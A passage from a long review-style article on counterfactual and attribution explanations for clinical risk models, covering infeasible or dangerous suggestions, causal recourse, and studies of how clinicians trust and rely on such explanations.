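Nobody can follow advice to be younger, so an impossible suggestion wastes time and may reduce users' confidence in the software. People can follow an inadvisable suggestion and harm the patient. The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. A fixed rule can block suggestions to lower any patient's age, but the risk of an operation has to be weighed against the risk of not operating, and the answer varies between patients and sometimes from day to day.

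Some counterfactuals describe harmful changes by design. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* presents three counterfactuals that would change a patient's predicted risk from low to high, and two of them raise resting blood pressure. The paper notes that such a change is not clinically appropriate. These counterfactuals do no harm as long as nobody takes them as advice.

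### Hard cases

Ageing happens to everyone, but it isn't an action. Karimi and colleagues give "age can only increase" as an example of a condition on actions, but a rule based on it would block "be 55" for a 60-year-old and allow "be 80". Ferrario and Loi handle this better, citing ageing by 20 years as feasible but not actionable. Doctors do sometimes use ageing. For example, a surgeon may postpone a planned operation on an infant until the child is bigger. The action there is the postponement, and a counterfactual that changes only the age omits its other consequences, such as the risk that the child's condition gets worse in the meantime.

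A suggested change can be impossible because there is too little time to make it. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by defining every action as a change that takes effect at a future time $t+\tau$, where $t$ is now and $\tau$ is how long the action takes. A change is then actionable only if $\tau$ is no longer than the time available. The 60-year-old in the earlier worked example had to lower their BMI from 30 to about 26.7 to clear the flag. For someone 1.70 metres tall, that means losing nearly 10 kilograms, which takes about 19 weeks at half a kilogram a week. The advice is useful at a routine check-up but not the night before surgery, even though the model, the record and the counterfactual are the same.

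The target also changes while the patient is working towards it. If the weight loss takes a year, the patient will be 61, which adds 0.08 to the score and lowers the BMI they must reach from 26.7 to 26. In De Toni and colleagues' simulations, advice from existing methods became less reliable over time, especially when the underlying trend was stronger. The hospital may also change the model. Ferrario and Loi describe people who make every change a counterfactual specified and then get the same unfavourable prediction because someone has retrained the model in the meantime. A loan applicant's effort would then be wasted, but a patient would still keep any health benefit from the weight loss.

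A drug that suits most patients can be contraindicated for a particular patient, meaning that something about that patient makes it dangerous. Beta blockers help many people with heart disease, but some of these drugs can set off a severe attack in a person with asthma. A model with an input for beta blockers but none for asthma would make the same suggestion whether or not the patient had asthma. Comparing the patient with similar patients, as Li and colleagues do, would not catch the problem either, because many people in the group take the drug safely. The suggestion is inadvisable rather than impossible, since a pharmacist could dispense the tablets. Doctors occasionally give a contraindicated drug when the alternative is worse, so even a complete list of contraindications couldn't settle every case.

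### What a feature list can show

A developer can identify some impossible suggestions from the list of features and their definitions, but whether others are impossible depends on the particular patient's circumstances at the time.

| Failure | What someone needs to know to catch it |
|---|---|
| Changed sex or lower age | The feature list |
| Fewer past pregnancies or admissions | The feature list and the patient's current value |
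| Values that contradict each other by definition | How each feature is calculated |
| Values that rarely occur together | Records of similar patients, and clinical judgement |
| A laboratory value offered as a target | What each test measures and what moves it |
| An altered earlier reading | The time of each reading |
| A closed treatment window | When this patient fell ill |
| Missing equipment or staff | The hospital, today |
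| A contraindicated drug | The patient's history, including anything not in the record |

Kothari and colleagues similarly distinguish inherent limits, which apply to everyone and which a developer can read from a data dictionary, from personal limits, which someone has to ask about. They point out that the changes open to one patient are always a subset of those the inherent limits allow, so if none of the allowed changes alters the prediction, nothing the patient does will alter it. If one of them does alter it, the patient may still be unable to make that change.

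Kothari and colleagues give an example of a loan model that uses only whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Neither answer can change from yes to no. The most accurate model in their example refuses all 42 applicants for whom both are true, and nothing those applicants do can change the decision. In medicine, a prediction that the patient cannot change may be correct, because an old patient with two past heart attacks is at high risk. An explanation program should then return nothing, even if a blank screen looks like a fault.

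Limiting which features can change may often leave the search with no counterfactual. When Asemota and Hooker let DiCE alter only vital signs, it found none for 109 of the 229 patients. Even that limit was loose, because a patient's breathing rate, like a laboratory value, is partly a result of illness.

Published actionability scores mostly measure whether suggested changes stay within set limits on a list of features. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, keeps a catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, which describes the measure as the share of counterfactuals that satisfy limits such as fixed features and allowed ranges. A method can score 100% and still suggest a beta blocker to someone with asthma. The limits can also have gaps. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) warns that a feature that can change in theory may be a proxy for one that can't. In American hospital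 records, for example, Medicare coverage is largely a proxy for being 65 or over, so a program that isn't allowed to change age could suggest a different insurer instead. The paper calls deciding what counts as actionable a major open challenge.

Someone has to check the remaining suggestions against the individual patient. Clinicians using the CLIX-M checklist rate how actionable an explanation is in a specific case, for instance on a four-point scale from "not actionable at all" to "highly actionable". The checklist recommends involving several experts because their reasoning can differ.

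## Why changing the model's input is not the same as treating the patient

A nurse can turn down a patient's oxygen in a few seconds. No list of fixed features would rule the change out, and a counterfactual explanation may truthfully report that the patient's predicted risk would be lower with less oxygen. Someone who takes this as advice reasons roughly as follows:

1. The model predicts that this patient will get worse.
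2. If feature X were lower, the model would predict a lower risk.
3. Staff can lower X.
4. Lowering X will therefore help the patient.

The first three statements can all be true while the conclusion is false, because a fall in the prediction is a change in the model's output, and the conclusion is about the patient. The argument also needs the premise that patients with a low X do better because their X is low. Training a prediction model doesn't test this premise, since it rewards any feature that helps predict the outcome. Such a feature may cause the outcome, but it may also be an early sign of it or reflect what the staff already suspected.

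### Oxygen as a sign of illness

In the ward counterfactual from Brown and colleagues, the lower oxygen readings came from the record of another patient, who was probably less ill and needed less oxygen.

Staff turn oxygen down every day, but normally only when the patient's blood stays well supplied without it. A low setting in hospital records is therefore associated with recovery, or with never having been short of oxygen. If a nurse turns it down for a patient who still needs it, the oxygen in the blood drops, and a severe shortage can kill. The body usually responds with faster breathing and a faster heartbeat, though the counterfactual has both slowing down. The risk score might improve for a few minutes, because the software could register the new setting before the patient's other readings reacted.

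A model can learn a misleading pattern. Suppose, for example, that a hospital has 1,000 ward patients, 200 of them seriously ill, and that extra oxygen halves every patient's chance of deteriorating.

| | On extra oxygen | Deteriorate | No extra oxygen | Deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 180 | 36 (20%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 1 (1%) | 700 | 14 (2%) |
| All | 280 | 37 (13%) | 720 | 22 (3%) |

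A model that uses only the oxygen setting predicts a 13% risk of deterioration for patients on oxygen and 3% for the others. If someone edits the records of the 280 patients on oxygen to show that they are not on it, the model predicts that about 9 of them will deteriorate, down from 37, but 74 will deteriorate if someone actually takes the oxygen away.

A model that also knew exactly how ill each patient was would learn that oxygen helps. The other 54 features in Brown and colleagues' network, which include vital signs and laboratory tests, provide some of this information. But one reading of delivered oxygen still raised the predicted risk far more than the average reading did. This suggests that the oxygen setting carried information about the patient's state that the other features lacked, perhaps something a nurse had noticed at the bedside. The researchers checked that the explanations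 looked sensible, but their paper does not discuss what would happen to a patient if someone acted on this one.

### The patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of a model learning from the effects of treatment. In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

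Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. Without it, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

Nobody would try to give a patient asthma, so the danger here came from acting on the prediction itself. *From algorithms to action* explains why this can happen with any model of patient outcomes. Such a model estimates how likely an outcome is if doctors keep treating patients as they did when the data were collected. Once a hospital uses the model to change treatment decisions, that condition no longer holds.

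The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They could have repaired the asthma problem in the networks, but they had no way to see what else the networks had learned. For instance, the networks might also have learned to treat pregnancy as low risk, if pregnant women had low death rates because doctors treated them aggressively.

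Caruana and colleagues later trained a new kind of model on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, so a doctor can look at every part of it. It again gave a lower risk to people with asthma. It did the same for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An expert can delete or redraw such a curve, but has to supply the right value from medical knowledge, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

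In the same data, most patients had a blood urea nitrogen level of zero, the code for a test that nobody had run or a result that staff assumed was normal. The model rated these patients as lower risk, apparently because doctors order the test less often for people who look healthy. A counterfactual search on such data could suggest a level of zero, which in practice means advising the doctor not to run the test.

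### Editing a record and intervening on a patient

An edited input is a different number in the record, which the model then scores as though it belonged to a real patient. An intervention is an act that changes the patient, with all its consequences. Statisticians mark the difference with a special notation:

$$P(Y=1\mid X=x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(Y=1\mid do(X=x))$$

The left expression is the chance of the outcome among patients who happen to have the value $x$. The right expression is the chance if someone set X to $x$ for every patient. In the invented hospital, the patients who were not on oxygen had a 3% risk of deterioration. If staff had withheld oxygen from everyone, 96 of the 1,000 patients (9.6%) would have deteriorated. If staff had given everyone oxygen, 4.8% would have deteriorated, although the patients who were actually on oxygen had a 13% risk.

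To calculate the effect of an intervention, researchers often use a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value from its causes. Intervening on X replaces X's equation with a fixed value. This removes the influence of whatever used to determine X, such as a nurse's judgement, but keeps all of X's effects on other variables.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses such models to search for the action that takes the least effort and whose consequences lead to the wanted prediction, rather than for the nearest altered record. Its example is a bank that grants a loan when the applicant's salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank falls $25,000 short. The nearest altered records have a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

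But people who earn more also save more. Suppose that applicants save 30% of their salary. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. It works out what is particular to this applicant. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the applicant has $2,500 that the salary does not account for.
2. It sets the salary to a new value, say $85,000.
3. It works out what follows. The balance rises to $25,500 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000, and the total reaches $225,000.

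A $10,000 raise is enough, although the edited record included a $25,000 raise. The same thing happens in medicine when a change has helpful side effects. If the age and BMI model from the earlier example also used blood pressure, a patient who lost weight would usually lower both BMI and blood pressure, and would need to lose less weight than the model's BMI coefficient alone implies.

A suggested change can also fail because of its side effects. In Karimi and colleagues' second example, farmers move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better harvest when the paddy's record is edited to place it there. Higher ground is colder, and the cold may cancel the gain. Karimi and colleagues proved that acting on a counterfactual is sure to produce the edited record only if the changed features affect no other feature. Few things that doctors can change in a patient meet that condition.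 For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure may also change heart rate and kidney test results.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can guarantee an action will get the wanted prediction without a causal model's true equations, which are generally unknown. They instead look for actions that will probably work. One version of their approach needs only a diagram of which variables affect which, and estimates an action's average effect on people similar to the person seeking help.

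### Improving the outcome as well as the prediction

Even a correct calculation of what an action does to every feature can lead to useless advice. Suppose a ward model counts fever towards its risk score. A nurse can give paracetamol within minutes, which brings the temperature down and may well lower the score, but if an infection caused the fever, the patient still has the infection.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed that recommended actions be required to improve both the prediction and the outcome it predicts. Their *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) develops the idea, using the example of a hospital that screens visitors for Covid with a model based on symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may pass the screening but is as infectious as before. Vaccination, by contrast,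 lowers the chance of infection.

Their method looks for the cheapest action $a$ that meets the condition

$$P(\text{good outcome after the action}\mid do(a),\,x)\;\ge\;\gamma$$

where $x$ is the person's record and $\gamma$ is the level of confidence the user asks for, such as 90%. The model's prediction does not appear in the condition at all. An action can qualify only by changing something that causes the outcome, so cough drops drop out automatically.

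| Method | What must change | What the developer needs to know | For a feverish patient with a bacterial infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The prediction, after an edit to the record | The prediction model | "Temperature 37 °C instead of 39 °C" |
| Causal recourse | The prediction, after an action and its effects on other features | Also how the features affect one another | Give paracetamol |
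| Improvement-focused recourse | The outcome | Also what causes the outcome | Give antibiotics |

König and colleagues tested all three methods on four datasets for which they knew the true causes, because they had written the equations. In the three datasets where a person could change the prediction without changing the outcome, the first two methods produced improvement rates close to zero. In one of these, where the model predicted programming skill, both methods recommended that applicants polish their profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub, for instance by adding more commits. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience, which takes much more effort. These results show that the problem can be severe when such shortcuts exist, but simulated data can't show how often they exist in hospital models.

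The new method also requires more knowledge than hospitals usually have. One version needs the full set of equations, and the other needs the diagram of causes and the assumption that no unrecorded factor affects two of the variables. That assumption would rarely hold on a ward, since how ill a patient looks affects both the oxygen setting and the nurse's decision to call a doctor.

Most methods still aim to change the prediction. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) notes that they typically ignore whether the recommended action helps. It adds that the model's predictions also become less accurate as people change their features without changing their outcomes. If every nurse gave paracetamol before the software took a reading, a normal temperature would soon be a poor sign that a patient was well.

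### How far the numbers differ

The edited record gets the direction of the effect wrong for oxygen, but for established causes of disease it usually gets the direction right and the size wrong. In *Making predictions under interventions*, Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024) measured this error in size using the records of 453,451 people whom doctors in New Zealand had assessed for risk of heart disease and stroke. They refitted the existing risk model, which predicts hospital admission or death from these diseases within five years, and then estimated what would happen if smokers quit and if people with high blood pressure or high cholesterol lowered it.

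Lin and colleagues made each estimate in several ways. The simplest was to change one entry in the record, for example from "current smoker" to "ex-smoker", and nothing else. They included this method because they believe doctors commonly use it. The other methods were causal. One compared people who had made the change with people who had not, after weighting the two groups to resemble each other in age, diabetes and other recorded characteristics. Another took the size of the effect from published studies.

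The median risk for smokers was 3.9%. After quitting, it was 2.5% based on the edited record and 2.8% based on the most cautious causal estimate. For people with high cholesterol, the median risk was 3.1%. After lowering their cholesterol, it was 2.2% based on the edited record and 2.8% based on the most cautious causal estimate. A patient who relied on the edited record might therefore expect three times as much benefit from lowering their cholesterol as the causal estimate supports.

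The causal estimates also varied. For high blood pressure, the estimated median risk after treatment ranged from 3.2% to 4.5%, compared with a baseline of 4.9%. A hospital that replaces edited records with causal methods will therefore be estimating the effect of treatment, but the estimate may be quite uncertain. Lin and colleagues advise researchers to state their causal assumptions and try several methods.

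### Attributions that name unchangeable features

People can make the same mistake with attribution explanations, by treating the feature with the highest score as the thing to fix. The 60-year-old with a BMI of 30 from the earlier worked example shows how little the ranking has to do with fixing anything. Compare this patient with an average patient who is 50 and has a BMI of 28. With the same weights as before, the contributions are

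$$0.08\times(60-50)=0.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.12\times(30-28)=0.24 .$$

Age accounts for more than three quarters of the difference between the two patients' scores. An explanation that ranks reasons by how much they contribute would list age first, even though nobody can change a patient's age.

The BMI figure does not work as a guide either. It measures how far the patient is from the average, but at the average BMI of 28 the patient's score would still be 0.16 and the flag would stay on. The ranking also depends on the comparison, so two different rankings can both be correct for the same patient and model. When the comparison is a 60-year-old with a BMI of 25, age contributes nothing and BMI contributes 0.6.

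Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose a score that answers the practical question directly. Responsiveness is the share of the allowed changes to a feature that would change the prediction:

$$\text{responsiveness}=\frac{\text{allowed changes to the feature that give the wanted prediction}}{\text{all allowed changes to the feature}}$$

Suppose the patient's BMI can fall by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 whole points. Clearing the flag takes a fall of a little more than 3.33 points, so only falls of 4 and 5 clear it. BMI scores 2 out of 5, or 0.4. Age has no allowed changes, so it scores 0, which reverses the order of the two features.

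The score depends on how much change the developer allows. BMI would score 0 if it could fall by at most 3 points and 0.7 if it could fall by 10, even though losing weight would be no easier for the patient. Cheon and colleagues suggest a version that accounts for how hard each change is, but someone still has to specify that difficulty.

They tested the idea on lending data, where American law requires companies to tell people why they were refused. For each refusal they listed the four features with the highest scores, as lenders commonly do. With a logistic regression model and data on home equity loans, 77.3% of the lists from SHAP and 92.7% of those from LIME contained no feature that could change the decision on its own. Part of the reason was that 22.2% of the refused applicants could not have reversed the decision by any change, and another 36.8% would have had to change at least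 two features together. The other 41% could have reversed it by changing one feature, but the lists often left that feature out.

Dropping the unchangeable features from the SHAP lists barely helped, since 70.3% of the lists still contained nothing useful. A hospital that only hides age and sex from an explanation should therefore not expect the remaining features to be good targets. The figures vary a good deal, though, and on another of the three lending datasets, 46.8% of SHAP lists from the same type of model had no responsive feature. Comparable figures for hospital models would depend on the features and on what staff can change.

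A feature can also be responsive in the wrong direction. One applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 could get the loan only by earning at least $581 less. Another, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have got it at 66% but not at 55%. The responsiveness score could mislead in medicine too, because it still counts changes in the prediction. If lowering the oxygen setting were enough to clear the alert, oxygen would score well, and the explanation would rank a dangerous change near the top.

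### What sepsis models explain

Many such lists come from intensive care research. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for adults in intensive care with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Explanations appeared in 64 of the studies, most often as SHAP scores. They usually ranked features across all patients, and few studies connected them to a treatment decision or a change in what clinicians did. Only three of the 75 studies tested their models prospectively.

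The highest-ranked features included age, lactate, measures of kidney function and the use of vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. Vasopressors pose the same problem as oxygen. Doctors give them to the sickest patients, so a model will associate them with death, and a doctor who stopped them to lower the score could kill the patient. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment is mixed up with its effect. Mazza and colleagues warn that lactate, mechanical ventilation and kidney failure may also reflect how ill a patient is or how the illness is developing.

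Of the 75 studies, 69 used versions of the same public database, MIMIC, so they are not 75 independent pieces of evidence. If the hospital that supplied the data tended to start vasopressors early or late, most of the models will have learned from that habit.

### Explanations for checking a model

Many researchers would reply, as König and colleagues do in their 2021 paper, that explanations were never supposed to help anyone choose a treatment. Someone auditing a model needs to see everything that moves its predictions, including features that nobody can change and shortcuts that do no good. For someone who wants to act, the list should be much shorter and based on real-world causes, which the model may not contain. Leaving oxygen out of an explanation because lowering it is dangerous would make the explanation more useful as advice but less accurate as a description of the model.

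The pneumonia project shows how valuable the auditor's kind of explanation can be. The asthma rule was useless as advice, but finding it probably spared patients from a dangerous trial. Similarly, the ward counterfactual could show a developer that the network's score depends on what nurses do as well as on patients' condition. If a hospital adopted a policy of giving everyone more oxygen, its scores would rise even if nobody was sicker.

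This defence works better for developers than for clinicians on a ward. Brown and colleagues showed their explanations to nurses and physicians, and write that knowing why a model flags a patient lets clinicians make "more informed decisions about what to do next", which goes beyond checking the model. The same temptation exists with readable models, and Caruana and colleagues caution that theirs is easy to interpret causally although it rests on correlations. Adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change the shape of some of the other curves, but not the effects of the treatments.

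Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend ordinary prediction models on different grounds. They were answering an article suggesting that a model without causal knowledge might be futile or even harmful. They argue that such a model is useful because it identifies people at high risk, so that doctors can offer them a treatment that has been shown to work on average. They agree that entering a treatment into the model does not show what a patient's risk would be under that treatment.

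To prevent heart disease, British doctors use a model named QRISK and consider offering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to patients whose ten-year risk is above 10%. For many older patients, age is the main reason for a high score. A statin still makes sense for them because trials have shown that it lowers the risk of people whose age put them over the threshold. The decision needs a good prediction and a good trial, and a list of reasons for the score adds little to either.

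A deterioration alert is harder to use in this way because the patient might have pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung or a failing heart, and each needs a different treatment. An explanation can still help without recommending anything. If it shows that the amount of oxygen delivered raised the score, the sensible response is to find out why the patient needs so much.

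## Whether clinicians trust these explanations

Trust is a clinician's stated or felt confidence in a system, while reliance is what the clinician does with its output. A nurse may say she trusts a deterioration model but ignore an alert because she has just examined the patient, while another may doubt the model but follow every alert because hospital policy requires it. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting how often people follow the system's advice.

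Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. If a model is right 60% of the time, a clinician who believes all its predictions trusts it too much. A good explanation would raise trust in right predictions and lower it in wrong ones, so a finding that explanations "increase trust" is not enough to tell whether they helped.

Questionnaires are weak evidence of trust. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) note that critics consider such scales unreliable and open to bias, partly because people misread the answer options. Questions about explanations are even harder to answer, because a clinician who reports that an explanation raised her trust has to guess how much she would have trusted the same prediction without it. The answers are even weaker evidence of reliance, because they describe feelings rather than decisions.

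### How nurses and physicians rated three kinds of explanation

Brown and colleagues, whose ward counterfactual included less oxygen, showed clinicians all three kinds of explanation for the same patients. They recruited nurses and physicians in critical care and hospital medicine from two American academic health systems. Of the 62 people who started the survey, 39 finished it: 21 nurses, 17 physicians (11 still in training) and one person who gave no role.

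The researchers created five synthetic patients for the survey by taking real records the model had rated as high risk and shifting some readings to make the patients look sicker. An expert clinician on the team checked that the results were realistic. For each patient, participants saw a table of 13 of the model's 55 features and ranked the five they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule, one at a time and in random order. After each explanation, they could change their ranking, and they rated several statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

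| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation raised my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It improved my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of features ranked differently afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Participants mildly agreed that every kind of explanation raised their trust. A score of 0.37 is about a third of the way from "neutral" to "agree somewhat". Attributions scored highest on every measure, but their lead in trust over counterfactuals was only 0.17 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, patients and the order of the explanations. When participants rated each kind in general at the end of the survey, the ranking was the same (0.74, 0.46 and 0.41), but the gaps were no longer statistically significant.

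The last row of the table comes closest to measuring behaviour because it counts choices rather than opinions. Participants moved about one feature for every two counterfactuals they saw. But they were choosing which features indicated risk, not what to do for the patient. Brown and colleagues did not ask whether anyone would act on the suggested values, for instance by turning down the oxygen. A nurse could have rated that counterfactual highly because they correctly read it as a sign of illness, and still have left the oxygen unchanged.

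All five patients in the survey were meant to be at high risk, so every alert was justified. The results therefore can't show whether the same explanations would have raised trust in a false alarm.

Of the 23 written comments about counterfactuals, 15 were negative and 4 were positive, whereas 15 of the 24 comments about attributions were positive. The researchers sorted the comments by tone, not by reason, so participants may have disliked counterfactuals because the values made no clinical sense or only because the charts were hard to read. Still, of the 18 participants who asked to see several kinds of explanation together, 15 included counterfactuals and 15 included attributions.

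After using explanations, physicians raised their average rating of how important they are from 1.50 to 1.89, while the nurses' rating stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suspect that explanations help less with nursing work, which more often follows set protocols. If so, the staff who adjust the oxygen may give the explanations the least attention.

In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, three physicians rated AI-generated explanations of 50 cases on seven qualities. They rated counterfactual reasoning lowest, with an average of 1.77 on a scale whose midpoint was 3.

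### When the software is wrong

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, measured what people did when most of the software's outputs were wrong. Seven therapists, with an average of almost 13 years in stroke rehabilitation, and ten university students with no such experience watched videos of stroke patients bringing a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They scored how far the arm moved and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning. A neural network scored the same movements.

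Each participant used two versions of the software. One showed the three features with the highest SHAP scores. The other also explained, in a few lines of text, how those features would have to change for the network to give a different score. Participants gave their own score first, then saw the network's score with its explanation and gave a final one. In each version, five of the network's eight outputs were wrong.

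Wrong outputs made people less accurate than they had been on their own, with either version. On the F1 score, a 100-point measure of accuracy, therapists lost 8.6 points with attributions alone and 2.8 points when they also had counterfactuals. The students lost 18.0 and 14.0 points, respectively.

Lee and Chew's headline result is that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21%. That figure is really the net gain in right decisions, 29 out of 136. With counterfactuals, participants accepted 39 fewer wrong outputs, but they also rejected 10 more right ones. Dividing their counts by the number of right and wrong outputs each group saw gives a clearer picture:

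| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| More rejections of wrong outputs | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| More rejections of right outputs | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 (9%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |

The therapists became about equally sceptical of right and wrong outputs, so their decisions improved overall only because most of the outputs were wrong. At these rates, counterfactuals would improve therapists' decisions only if the software were wrong at least 48% of the time, and no hospital should use software that is wrong that often. The students were better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and their threshold is about 19%. With only seven therapists, though, a few different answers would change these figures substantially.

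The students' results are also hard to reconcile. They rejected far more wrong outputs with counterfactuals, yet seeing a wrong output reduced their accuracy almost as much as before. They may already have been judging those videos better before the software showed them anything, in which case the counterfactuals account for only part of the increase in rejections.

Stated trust moved in the same direction as reliance. Participants rated their trust in the version with attributions alone at 74 out of 100 and in the version with counterfactuals at 45, although both were right in 37.5% of cases. Lee and Chew take the lower score as a sign of better calibration. But participants also found the version with counterfactuals more frustrating and less useful, and took 75 seconds per decision with it instead of 57. Their irritation may have lowered their ratings on every question, including trust.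 It would also explain why the therapists rejected correct outputs more often.

To avoid infeasible suggestions, Lee and Chew let the search change only the three highest-scoring features and kept it within ranges taken from patients' normal movement, so none of the counterfactuals in this experiment should have been impossible. The explanations were also hard to mistake for treatment advice. According to one, the network would have scored the arm's movement as limited if the shoulder and elbow had moved less, which nobody would take as a goal for the patient. Participants used the counterfactuals only to check a judgement.

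### Single values and ranges

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept a system's recommendations, and others in which explanations led clinicians to trust a model more than they should have. In an experiment reported in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, dose recommendations alone did little for clinicians' accuracy, while recommendations with reasonable explanations improved it significantly. The researchers suggest that doctors may be unwilling to use advice from a black box.

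Röber and colleagues list some studies in which counterfactual explanations increased trust and others in which they did not, and they suspect that the usual format is part of the problem. Most methods give a single target value for each feature, such as a heart rate of 82. An interval counterfactual gives a range instead, such as 75 to 90.

Röber and colleagues tested this on 236 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants were not clinicians, and they estimated Dutch house prices with help from a model. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no explanation, SHAP scores, single-value counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. At the end of the experiment, participants chose 30 times whether to let the model estimate a price or estimate it themselves. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift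 card, so their choices showed how much they relied on the model and not only their opinion of it.

Only the group given interval counterfactuals chose the model significantly more often than the group given no explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, because every group then relied on the model most of the time. The kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is stronger evidence that intervals help than that they work better than single values.

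Explanations that give ranges might suit medicine, where clinicians already work with normal and target ranges. But a range can be as wrong as a single value. If clinicians found a suggested range of lower oxygen settings more convincing than a single setting, the patient would be in more danger.

### Doctors and patients

Patients may like counterfactuals more than clinicians do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning.

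Satisfaction differs from trust, and even more from reliance, but the result is still a reason for caution about showing counterfactuals to patients directly. Patients know less than clinicians, so they are less able to spot a harmful suggestion, and "if your BMI were 18, your risk would be lower" sounds like something they could act on at home. In Lee and Chew's experiment, wrong outputs also misled the students more than the therapists.

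*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of skin disease diagnosis in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses. According to the account, a polished explanation can give patients an unearned sense of expertise and convince them of a wrong diagnosis. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

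### What clinicians base their trust on

In long interviews about trust, clinicians tend to rank explanations below other considerations. Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The interviewers showed them real alerts, each with two explanations from different attribution methods. For one patient, one method's main factor matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the other method's three factors did.

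The disagreement bothered few of the clinicians. Six of the 14 said they trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation wasn't great, because finding out what was wrong was the staff's job anyway. This attitude protects patients from bad explanations, since a nurse who goes to the bedside after every alert isn't relying on the stated reasons. But every alert in the interviews was correct, so the clinicians never had to decide whether an odd explanation was a sign that the prediction was wrong.

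Twelve of the 14 said they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own reasoning. This is sensible up to a point, because an experienced doctor's reasoning is usually good evidence. But doctors can also come to trust an explanation because it repeats what they already believe, even when they and the model are both wrong.

Ten participants wanted explanations they could use, with information such as trends in vital signs instead of routine facts. One nurse pointed out that staff already know a long hospital stay raises the risk of complications, so an explanation that names it adds little. Staff also can't shorten the time a patient has already spent in hospital. A senior doctor said he would use the tool to decide which patients to see first, but not which drug to give or at what dose. By that standard, a counterfactual is acceptable as an explanation of an alert but not as a treatment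 plan.

Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026) interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41 for *Towards HCXAI*. The professionals ranked clinical validation and bias above explainability as grounds for trust, but they consistently asked for explanations too. For *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted guidance on how to act on an output more than technical transparency, and they largely left trust and accountability to their institutions. A doctor may therefore use a tool because the hospital approved it, without having an opinion of its explanations.

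### When an explanation looks wrong

Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *MiMICRI*, observed how a specialist reacts to a counterfactual that could not exist. Their tool explains a model that looks for hypertension (high blood pressure) in moving MRI scans of the heart. It replaces one part of the heart in a patient's scan with the same part from a patient with the opposite prediction. If the prediction changes, the replaced part must have influenced it.

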